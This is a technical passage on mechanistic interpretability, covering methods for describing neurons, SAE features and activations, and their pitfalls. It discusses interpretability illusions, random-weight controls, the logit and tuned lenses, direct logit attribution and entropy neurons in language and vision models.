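A polysemantic neuron may not fit any single description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides the job among several language-model agents. One writes a broad description from texts that strongly activate the neuron, and another splits it into separate conditions. The system groups similar conditions and treats each group as one meaning. A final agent rewrites the description of each meaning for up to five rounds and keeps the version whose predicted activations correlate best with the real ones.

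They applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers, and found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, such as from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of Llama. Some of that gain may come from selecting the best of many candidates. Choi and colleagues' scores differed by 0.04 on average between the texts they had used for selection and fresh ones, nearly as much as the smallest of these gains.

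The number of meanings is also less precise than it looks. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's single-description method gave the description "names of certain US cities", such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and towns anywhere in the world. The third includes the other two. The neuron may well respond to college towns in general and to Rolla in particular, but the three meanings are hardly separate concepts.

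### Agents that test their own descriptions

An agent can also choose its own experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early example called MAIA, which studies units in vision models. It can generate an image, edit one detail, compare the activations and decide what to try next. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies this approach to language models. Its agent compares competing descriptions by running tests that could prove them wrong, and a few rounds improved on the baseline descriptions. The system also works directly on neurons. In a model with very few non-zero weights, it recovered some neurons that people had identified by hand.

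Parkhamchuk and Payne had less success with a similar agent. They first checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's library for describing SAE features, and judged 19 inadequate. Their agent could write texts that should or should not activate a feature, including possible counterexamples to its current description. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent tried sentences about music videos, which did not activate the feature, and concluded that the feature responded to recorded evidence.

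The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, but its descriptions of 27 features scored 81.6 per cent on average, slightly below Delphi's 83.8 per cent. Human experts' descriptions scored only 67.6 per cent. For one feature, Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 per cent on detection, while a human description that added "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent. Parkhamchuk and Payne believe that the human descriptions were often more accurate because they covered weaker activations, but that the scoring model applied their qualifications poorly.

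They suggest that some SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, which would limit the score any method could reach. That is possible, but the sample was small, and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the automated descriptions and scored them. The agent also had an incentive to stop investigating. In one run, it tried 45 rephrasings of a description to gain 2 per cent. The scores did not reward descriptions of effects, so the agent rarely used its steering tool, which could have helped with features that are easier to describe by the tokens they promote.

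### Putting one activation into words

All of these methods describe a component across many inputs. A description of neuron n, such as "this neuron responds to rhyming words", is about the function that gives its activation a_n(x) on any text x. Other tools describe a whole activation vector h(x) from one position in one text, as in "the model is planning to rhyme with 'rabbit'". This vector usually comes from the residual stream, so every earlier component may have contributed to it.

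One approach, patchscopes, copies a vector from one run of a model into another run, whose prompt is designed to draw out what the vector contains. The second run can use a different model. Models can do this to some extent without special training, but training helps a lot. Researchers have trained "activation oracles" to answer questions about a vector, such as what language the text is in. This training requires examples with known answers, and a question can itself suggest an answer.

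*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Anthropic that learns to describe activations without known answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h in place of a token's embedding and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², using reinforcement learning for the verbaliser.

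Nothing in that objective requires readable text. To get the verbaliser started, the researchers first trained it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty discouraged it from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. They measured the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

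where h̄ is the average activation. The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced it only slightly, so the two models were probably not relying on a hidden code.

One test asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time. The explanation evidently reflected something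 that affected the next line.

Individual statements in these explanations are much less trustworthy. The verbaliser often produces false details about the text, such as a quotation that isn't there. Statements are more likely to be true if they describe the general theme rather than specifics, or if they recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing true statements harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking whether any single statement was true. A good reconstruction therefore shows that the explanation as a whole carries information about the vector, but some of its sentences may still be false.

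The method also takes a lot of compute. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Because the verbaliser is a large language model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot tell which part of a vector led to a particular statement, or whether the verbaliser inferred something that the vector did not contain. For example, an explanation that mentions a rabbit does not identify the neurons or SAE features responsible.

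The two kinds of description overlap when researchers insert a single feature's direction instead of a recorded activation, so that the model's answer describes the feature itself. EleutherAI suggests starting with these self-descriptions, comparing them with descriptions based on examples, and using the agents only for features whose descriptions conflict.

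## How descriptions of activation go wrong

A description can fit every example its author looked at and still be wrong about when the component activates, often because those examples were too narrow. A description can also be accurate but tell us little, because an untrained component would have received an equally convincing one.

### One neuron in different bodies of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meanings inside BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT adds a special token to each text, and researchers often use that token's final vector to represent the whole sentence. The team computed this 768-entry vector for 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. They called each entry a neuron, and for each neuron in a random selection,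 they listed the ten sentences with the highest activations in each source.

In the Quora data, neuron 221 activated most strongly on questions about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most all began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or somewhere similar. Someone with only the Quora data would probably have called it a neuron for song titles.

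Pairs of annotators then judged many such lists, mixed with lists of random sentences, without knowing which were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists but in only 14 per cent of the random ones. This suggests that the patterns were mostly real, but they did not carry over from one source to another. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others: one found 40 patterns in 25 lists, while another found 23 in 40 lists.

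The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The highest activations in one source may therefore be unremarkable in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the sources two at a time and found that the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, a top-ten list from the two sources combined would have come entirely from one source and not shown what the neuron did in the other.

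They also checked whether any meanings held across all four sources. They sorted each source's sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and tested whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. By chance this would happen for 2/5!, or about 1.7 per cent, of neuron-word pairs. Within a single source it happened for 23 to 30 per cent. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9 per cent, though chance would give about one in 13 million if the sources were independent. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but most of what looks meaningful in one source is confined to that source.

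They advise testing every description on several datasets. The problem may be less severe for MLP neurons than the experiment suggests, because the "neurons" it studied were entries of the residual stream, which has no special axes.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Using more sources does not help much if the explainer still reads only the top of each list. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this leaves out in ResNet-50, using 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. They set one neuron's activation to zero at a time and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each image. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and calculated what share of the total change came from the highest-ranked ones. The averages over all neurons were:

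| Strongest images | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

MILAN, a well-known method for describing vision neurons, uses only the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Each of these accounts for almost nine times as much of the neuron's effect on the output as an average image, but together they account for about 0.25 per cent of the total. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top tenth of images accounts for 39 per cent of it, compared with 12 per cent in the first layer.

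Descriptions based on the top images may still be right despite these figures. If a neuron responds to birds at every level of activation, 15 pictures of birds are enough to describe it. One neuron that Oikarinen and Weng examined comes close to this, although it favours different kinds of birds at different levels. Another, neuron 136, activates most strongly on scenes of snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs and similar animals. The older methods they tried on it all missed the dogs.

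They propose describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + …

where P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows concept c. Suppose that a neuron has a weight of 3 for snow and 1 for dogs. A ski slope gives 3, a dog in the snow gives 4 and a dog on a sofa gives 1. The strongest images will then all show snow, and a reader may take the occasional dog for a coincidence, but the formula includes the dog on the sofa as well.

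To find the concepts and weights, Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image, and fitted the formula to activations from the whole range. They allowed at most ten concepts per neuron. On held-out images, the predictions for ResNet-50 had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations. CLIP-Dissect, which describes a neuron from its top 100 images, scored 0.19, and MILAN scored 0.09.

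Part of that improvement comes from using more words. When researchers later limited the method to one concept per neuron, it scored 0.24, so covering the whole range accounts for perhaps a quarter of the gain over CLIP-Dissect. A correlation of 0.38 is still low, since it means the descriptions account for only about 14 per cent of the variation in activation.

Tests of descriptions can have the same blind spot. If human raters see only a neuron's strongest images, they can confirm that "animal" fits all of them, but they will never see the cats and horses that fail to activate a neuron for dogs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, therefore asked raters to judge images from the whole range, and correlated their judgements with the neuron's activation. Labelling all 50,000 images for one description would have cost about $600. To reduce this, they mostly chose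 images that were likely to affect the correlation, with probability

q(x) ∝ |ā(x) · c̄(x)|

where ā(x) is the neuron's activation and c̄(x) is SigLIP's guess at whether the concept is present, both relative to their averages. They drew a fifth of the images at random and weighted all the results to correct for the uneven sampling. With 180 images per neuron and three raters per image, each description cost $2.16 to test.

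Oikarinen and colleagues tested five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. Linear explanations did best even when limited to one concept, but the highest correlations were only about 0.2. Two newer methods that rely on language models, including the agent MAIA, did no better than simpler ones. They attributed this partly to the uneven quality of the descriptions and partly to descriptions that fit the most strongly activating images too closely.

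Rater errors also reduce these correlations. The estimated error rate was 23 per cent. At that rate, a rater judging 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50 of them would correctly mark about 38 and wrongly mark about 11,500. The study combined the three ratings with SigLIP's guess to reduce this noise. That may have favoured linear explanations, which also came from a SigLIP model. With human ratings alone, their lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant.

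### Random directions have patterns too

As a second control, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked random directions in BERT's vector space, each a mixture of all 768 neurons, and listed the sentences that activated each one most strongly. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 82 per cent of these lists, about the same as for single neurons.

Szegedy and colleagues had reported something similar for vision networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014). The images with the highest values along a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated a single unit. They concluded that individual units were not special. But the result can also make us doubt the method, since looking at the top images suggests a meaning for almost any direction.

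One reason descriptions of activation go wrong is that networks place similar inputs close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they tend to share a topic whether or not the network uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing the distances between the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances were more similar for neurons with a visible pattern than for those without one.

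A few unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten Quora sentences that most strongly activated each of 56 neurons, and the most isolated 1 per cent of Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of all places on the lists. The illusion still remained when the researchers left these sentences out.

### Untrained networks

SAEs were supposed to provide better units than neurons, and their features do get much better scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether those scores depend on the model having learned anything. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In one version they kept the trained embeddings, and in another they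 randomised those too. They also used the models from before training. They trained SAEs on the activations of each version, had a language model describe 100 features per SAE, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing.

For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions largely overlapped. In a further control, each token was given a new random embedding every time it appeared, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing, as they should have. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in the smaller models, which fits with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

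A random network can still have features that are easy to describe because its input is already organised. Suppose that the embeddings are a sparse combination of underlying features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which has the same sparse z and merely different directions. An SAE can then recover z from the output of a layer that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues show that a small random network with a nonlinearity seems to preserve this structure too, and perhaps to strengthen it, but they do not claim to know which effect explains the language-model results.

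Many of the features in the randomised models responded to just one token. A description such as "the token 'small'" may be correct for such a feature, but it isn't evidence of something the model learned. The explainer often wrote a more abstract description instead. For example, one feature's three strongest examples were on "Stark", in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the explainer described the feature as responding to people or entities that possess something or have authority over it.

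To separate these features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If p_t is the share of its total activation that falls on token t, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

A feature that activates only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy alone is not enough, because the control with ever-changing embeddings had high entropy but meaningless features. The trained model differed in that some of its features had both high entropy and a high description score.

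### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, each feature's writing vector had to stay close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A language model described 200 of the features, and the researchers scored the descriptions by detection, using 50 activating and 50 random inactive texts per feature. The average score was 88 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the ordinary SAE and 50 per cent for guessing.

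That near tie is less damaging to activation descriptions than it first appears, because a feature's writing vector does not determine when the feature activates, and training could still adjust the encoder freely. The writing vectors could also change direction considerably. If r is the random starting direction and m is any direction perpendicular to it, both unit vectors, then 0.8r + 0.6m satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with m.

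A more relevant control fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained only each feature's threshold and writing vector. It did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of features scoring above 0.7. So learned reading directions are, on average, easier to describe than random ones. But if the sample was representative, more than 20,000 of this SAE's 73,728 random directions would have reasonably good descriptions. A good score for one feature is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a real unit of the model.

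Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data that they built from known features. There were 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. All four SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for about 71 per cent of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly beats the randomised versions.

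### Synthesised images that mislead

Descriptions based on synthesised images avoid the bias of a particular dataset, but they depend on inputs that the network never meets in normal use. As Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues demonstrated in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), this makes such images easy to manipulate. To see how it could work, imagine that someone builds a unit with the activation

a(x) = g(x) · a_dog(x) + (1 − g(x)) · a_flower(x)

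where g(x) is 1 for ordinary photographs and 0 for anything else. On every photograph, the unit detects dogs. A researcher who synthesises an image starts from noise, where g is 0, so each adjustment that raises the activation makes the image more like a flower. The researcher will conclude that the unit detects flowers, which is false for every real input.

Comparing the synthesised image with real images that activate the unit would reveal a mismatch in this case, but it does not help against someone who manipulates both. Oikarinen and Weng cite two studies that manipulated descriptions based on the real inputs that activate a unit most strongly. They hope that descriptions covering a unit's whole activation range will be harder to corrupt, but they did not test this.

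### What better examples can repair

Defenders of activation descriptions can reply that most of these failures come from poorly chosen examples. Researchers who search several bodies of text and sample the whole range of activation should notice both the song titles and the dates, or both the snow and the dogs. They can also replace random negative examples with ones that fit the description but may not activate the component, such as "The bus stop closed" for the "stop" feature.

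Contrasting examples work best when they differ from an activating example in only one way. *LINE* (2026), which describes neurons in vision models, uses an image generator to remove the object named in the description and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. When it removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the neurons with those labels fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that the activations depended on those objects, at least in those pictures. It does not show that every steam train activates the second neuron, or that nothing else does. The image generator may also change more than the researchers intended.

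Better examples would also expose the false description of the "Stark" feature, since texts about other people's possessions would presumably not activate it. The explainer could then correct the description to "the token 'Stark'", which might pass every further test but would still describe a feature of an untrained network. Contrasting examples make descriptions more accurate, but only a comparison with random weights can show whether an accurate description reflects anything the network learned.

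Some components may also have no short, accurate description, as Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected of some SAE features. Linear explanations used between four and five concepts per ResNet-50 neuron on average but left most of the variation unexplained. Adding concepts would raise the score, but a list of fifty would hardly be easier to understand than the activations.

Finally, a sample can miss rare text that activates a neuron. If a neuron responds to a phrase that occurs in one text in a billion, a random sample of a million texts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing it. Missing the phrase may not matter for ordinary uses of a description, but an auditor looking for a hidden trigger needs to find such phrases.

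## Reading a component's direct effect on the output

A neuron that responds to French may make French more or less likely. We can often work out which from the weights, but not from recorded activations, however well we choose the examples. Multiplying the neuron's writing vector by the unembedding gives a list of the tokens whose logits it raises and lowers, without running the model on any text.

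### Direct logit attribution

Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. It relies on the fact that each logit is a sum with one term per component. If we leave out normalisation for now, a neuron with activation a and writing vector w_out changes the logit of token t by

change_t = a × (u_t · w_out)

Suppose that the residual stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary has four tokens. A neuron has the writing vector (2, 0, −1), and its activation is 0.5:

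| Token | Token vector u_t | u_t · w_out | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| fire | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| warm | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | −0.5 |
| cold | (1, 0, −1) | 3 | 1.5 |

We would say this neuron promotes words for cold things. It raises "cold" more than "ice" because its writing vector matches the vector for "cold" in two entries and the vector for "ice" in only one.

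Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the four tokens were equally likely before the neuron acted, "cold" would have a probability of about 51 per cent afterwards, "ice" 31, "fire" 11 and "warm" 7. "Fire" loses more than half of its probability even though its logit stays the same. A neuron that added 1 to every logit would not change the probabilities.

The dot products depend only on the weights, so the order of the tokens is the same whenever the activation is positive. If the activation is negative, as it can be in a gated neuron, the order reverses. With an activation of −0.5, our neuron would raise "warm" and lower "cold".

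The same multiplication works for anything a component adds to the stream, including an attention head's output on a particular text. It also works for the directions that SAE features write.

### The logit lens

We can also apply the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. This is the logit lens, which dates from a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it by comparing two formulas. If h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and W_U is the unembedding, then

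final logits = W_U norm(h_ℓ + everything that later layers add)

logit lens = W_U norm(h_ℓ)

The lens deletes the later layers' contributions and shows what the model would predict without them. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct logit attribution as a way to isolate how much one layer or head contributes to this reading. For example, if the lens gives "cold" a logit of 3 before a layer and 5 after it, the layer contributes 2, ignoring changes in normalisation.

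*PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite the lens's top token at layer 10, and that information the model goes on to use may never appear as a top token. The lens therefore may not be a reliable record of what the model "believes" at each layer, and some researchers limit what they conclude from it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as evidence of what one can decode there, not of what causes the output.

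### MLP layers as key-value memories

Researchers began to read neurons' writing vectors as lists of tokens because of an analogy with computer memory. A key-value memory stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a key and a value. It compares an input with each key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well their keys match. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that an MLP layer has almost the same form. Each neuron's reading vector acts as a key, its writing vector as the value, and its activation as the strength of the match.

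They studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They proposed that each key detects a pattern in the text so far and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. To test this, they found the piece of training text that activated each neuron most strongly and checked whether the next word was the token that the neuron's writing vector raised most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the agreement rose, reaching 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess from the vocabulary.

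The 3.5 per cent agreement rate comes from a strict test, which required one exact token after one particular text. Some neurons fit the proposal very well. For one neuron in layer 15, the writing vector raised "part" more than any other token, and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most strongly, as in "owing in large part". For another neuron, whose top token was "jail", the figure was only 4 per cent.

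The near-zero agreement in the lower layers may arise because those neurons do something other than predict the next word, or because their layers use different directions from the unembedding, in which case the token lists would be misleading. Geva and colleagues favoured the second explanation but left the question open.

A single neuron's list is also weak evidence of what its layer predicts. Between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons were active at a time, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. A token that many neurons raise slightly can outscore one that a single neuron raises a lot.

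A follow-up study asked people to interpret the lists. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, showed graduate students the 30 tokens that each writing vector raised most and asked them to find patterns shared by at least four. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "burgers" and "sushi". Another's consisted of words such as "which", "whose" and "whom". These are the shares of tokens that fitted a pattern:

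| Vectors | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' writing vectors | 55% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 23% | 16% |

This is a better result than Bolukbasi and colleagues got for activations in BERT, where random directions seemed to have patterns as often as neurons did. But random vectors still produced over 40 per cent as many matches as real ones, so a few related words at the top of a list are weak evidence. The task was also hard, taking 8.5 minutes per vector, because the tokens came without context and many were rare words or fragments. VocabProj, a more recent method, uses a language model to describe such lists.

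Geva and colleagues also tested whether the lists could be used to predict the effect of changing the activations. They picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank" and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 per cent, though the model's general predictions got somewhat worse. When an automatic toxicity grader chose the ten neurons, the share fell only to 52.7 per cent. The lists were therefore useful, but the size of the effect depended heavily on whether the researchers or the grader interpreted them.

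### Neurons that promote, suppress or split

The 2022 study concluded that MLP layers work mainly by promoting tokens. In GPT-2, a few neurons strongly raised the scores of the tokens that rose to first place. The tokens that lost first place received scores close to zero on average, which suggests that they were overtaken rather than pushed down. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score.

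*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) classifies neurons by their effects on the whole vocabulary. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and has little effect on most others. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron divides the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the logits of those that don't.

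Nobody has to read the lists to find these neurons, because each type leaves a different statistical trace. If z is the change in a token's logit, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the vocabulary, then

skew = average of ((z − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴

Skew is positive when the extreme values are mostly increases, and kurtosis is high when a few tokens account for most of the variation. We can calculate both for simplified neurons and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens:

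| Neuron | Skew | Kurtosis | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 9.8 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | −9.8 | 98 | 0.01 |
| Raises 500 tokens by 1, lowers 500 by 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gurnee and colleagues calculated such statistics for five copies of GPT-2 Medium trained from different random initial weights. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the model on, and at the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies and in five Pythia models. The Pythia models were an important check because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which could have produced the pattern artificially.

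Suppression neurons also show that activations can badly mislead us about effects. They activate far more often when the next token is in the set they suppress. The writing vector of one such neuron shows that it makes years less likely, but it activates just before years, so someone who read only its examples would probably conclude that it predicts them. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons activate when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many imperfect signals for and against a year into a better estimate.

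### The tuned lens

The logit lens works well on GPT-2, but Belrose and colleagues report that it fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM, GPT-Neo and a small OPT model. In BLOOM and OPT, its top token is often the current input token for more than half of the layers.

The logit lens's predictions can be systematically off even where they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once using the lens and once using the final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

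Part of the trouble is that later layers may add something on average, which the model relies on and the lens leaves out. Layers may also represent the same information along different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

tuned lens = W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the prediction as close as possible to the model's final output, and leaves the model unchanged. Training a full set takes under an hour on eight GPUs. The resulting predictions are much less biased and consistently more accurate.

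Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched layer 18 of a Pythia model for directions whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed those directions from the model itself. The sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model.

The drawback is that a lens trained to predict the final output may learn to predict an answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne, and a middle layer represents "France" but not yet "Paris". If "Paris" is often the output when the France direction is present, the tuned lens can learn to read that direction as "Paris". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that regression picks up concepts that later layers have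 yet to compute, whereas we want to know what the stream contains now. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the same tendency to skip ahead to the final answer. The opposite can happen in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's predictions.

Anthropic's more recent Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces A_ℓ with a matrix that needs no training. The matrix is the average derivative, over a thousand prompts, of the final residual stream at the current and later positions with respect to the stream at layer ℓ. It therefore estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the final stream on average. The logit lens is the special case in which this matrix is the identity.

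For a single neuron, the plain product u_t · w_out is part of the model's actual final logit, even if the neuron is in the first layer. The two newer lenses first multiply w_out by A_ℓ or by the Jacobian, which gives an estimate that includes some of what later layers usually do with the neuron's output. That estimate may be more useful, but it isn't the direct effect.

### What the token list leaves out

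Direct logit attribution ignores any influence that passes through later layers, which may be most of an early neuron's effect. This omission matters much less for neurons in the final layer, because no later heads or neurons receive their output.

Some effects also don't correspond to a short list of tokens. One example, from the review of Anthropic's paper, is the number twenty-two in a model that splits numbers into digits. The model may well have a direction for twenty-two, but it has no token for it. Some neurons affect nearly the whole vocabulary. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe neurons that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. The top of such a neuron's list might look like an arbitrary set of common words.

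The remaining assumption is that normalisation stays fixed. Direct logit attribution divides by the scale recorded during the run, but removing a component would change that scale. If s is the scale with the component and s′ the scale without it, the calculation misses

(1/s − 1/s′) × (the logits from the rest of the stream, before scaling)

The missing part scales all the other components' logits by the same factor. This keeps the logits in the same order but changes the gaps between them, and so changes how confident the model is.

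The error can be large. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured it for GPT-2 Small's attention heads by subtracting each head's output from the final residual stream and recalculating the scale. For the logit of the correct next token, direct logit attribution was off by 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect.

### Entropy neurons

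Some neurons affect the output almost entirely through the scale. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the final layer of GPT-2 Medium while looking at neurons with unusually large weights. They expected such neurons to do something important, because training penalised large weights. But this neuron's writing vector changed the logits more uniformly than any other neuron's in the model, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

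We can see how such a neuron works by adding a fourth dimension to our earlier example and giving every token vector a zero there. A neuron with the writing vector (0, 0, 0, 4) then has a dot product of zero with every token. Suppose that its activation is 1, that the rest of the stream is (2, 1, −2, 0), and that normalisation simply divides by the vector's length. Without the neuron the length is 3, and with it the length is 5:

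| Token | Logit without neuron | Logit with neuron | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 1.33 | 0.80 | 50% | 40% |
| ice | 0.67 | 0.40 | 25% | 27% |
| fire | 0.33 | 0.20 | 18% | 22% |
| warm | −0.67 | −0.40 | 7% | 12% |

The order stays the same, but the model gives "cold" a lower probability. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same effect when they fixed their neuron's activation at higher values. The scale grew, the rank of the correct token hardly changed, and the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, increased. They called this neuron an entropy neuron. A neuron one layer earlier wrote in nearly the opposite direction and made the predictions more confident. They warned that the full explanation may be more complicated, since in some cases raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced the entropy.

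To find where these neurons write, Stolfo and colleagues then used a singular value decomposition to rank directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The response drops almost to zero for roughly the last dozen directions. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those directions, so they increase the residual stream's norm while barely affecting any logit directly.

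To confirm that the neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss. They did this once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it fixed at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For the six entropy neurons, it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

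Stolfo and colleagues count as direct only the effect that remains when the scale is held fixed. If we instead count every effect that doesn't pass through a later component, an entropy neuron in the final layer has a substantial direct effect that the token list doesn't show. We can still find evidence of it in the weights by looking for long writing vectors that lie mostly in directions to which the unembedding barely responds.

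These neurons also seem to be useful. Those that reduce the model's confidence raise its loss when its prediction is right and lower it when the prediction is wrong, so they hedge against confident mistakes.

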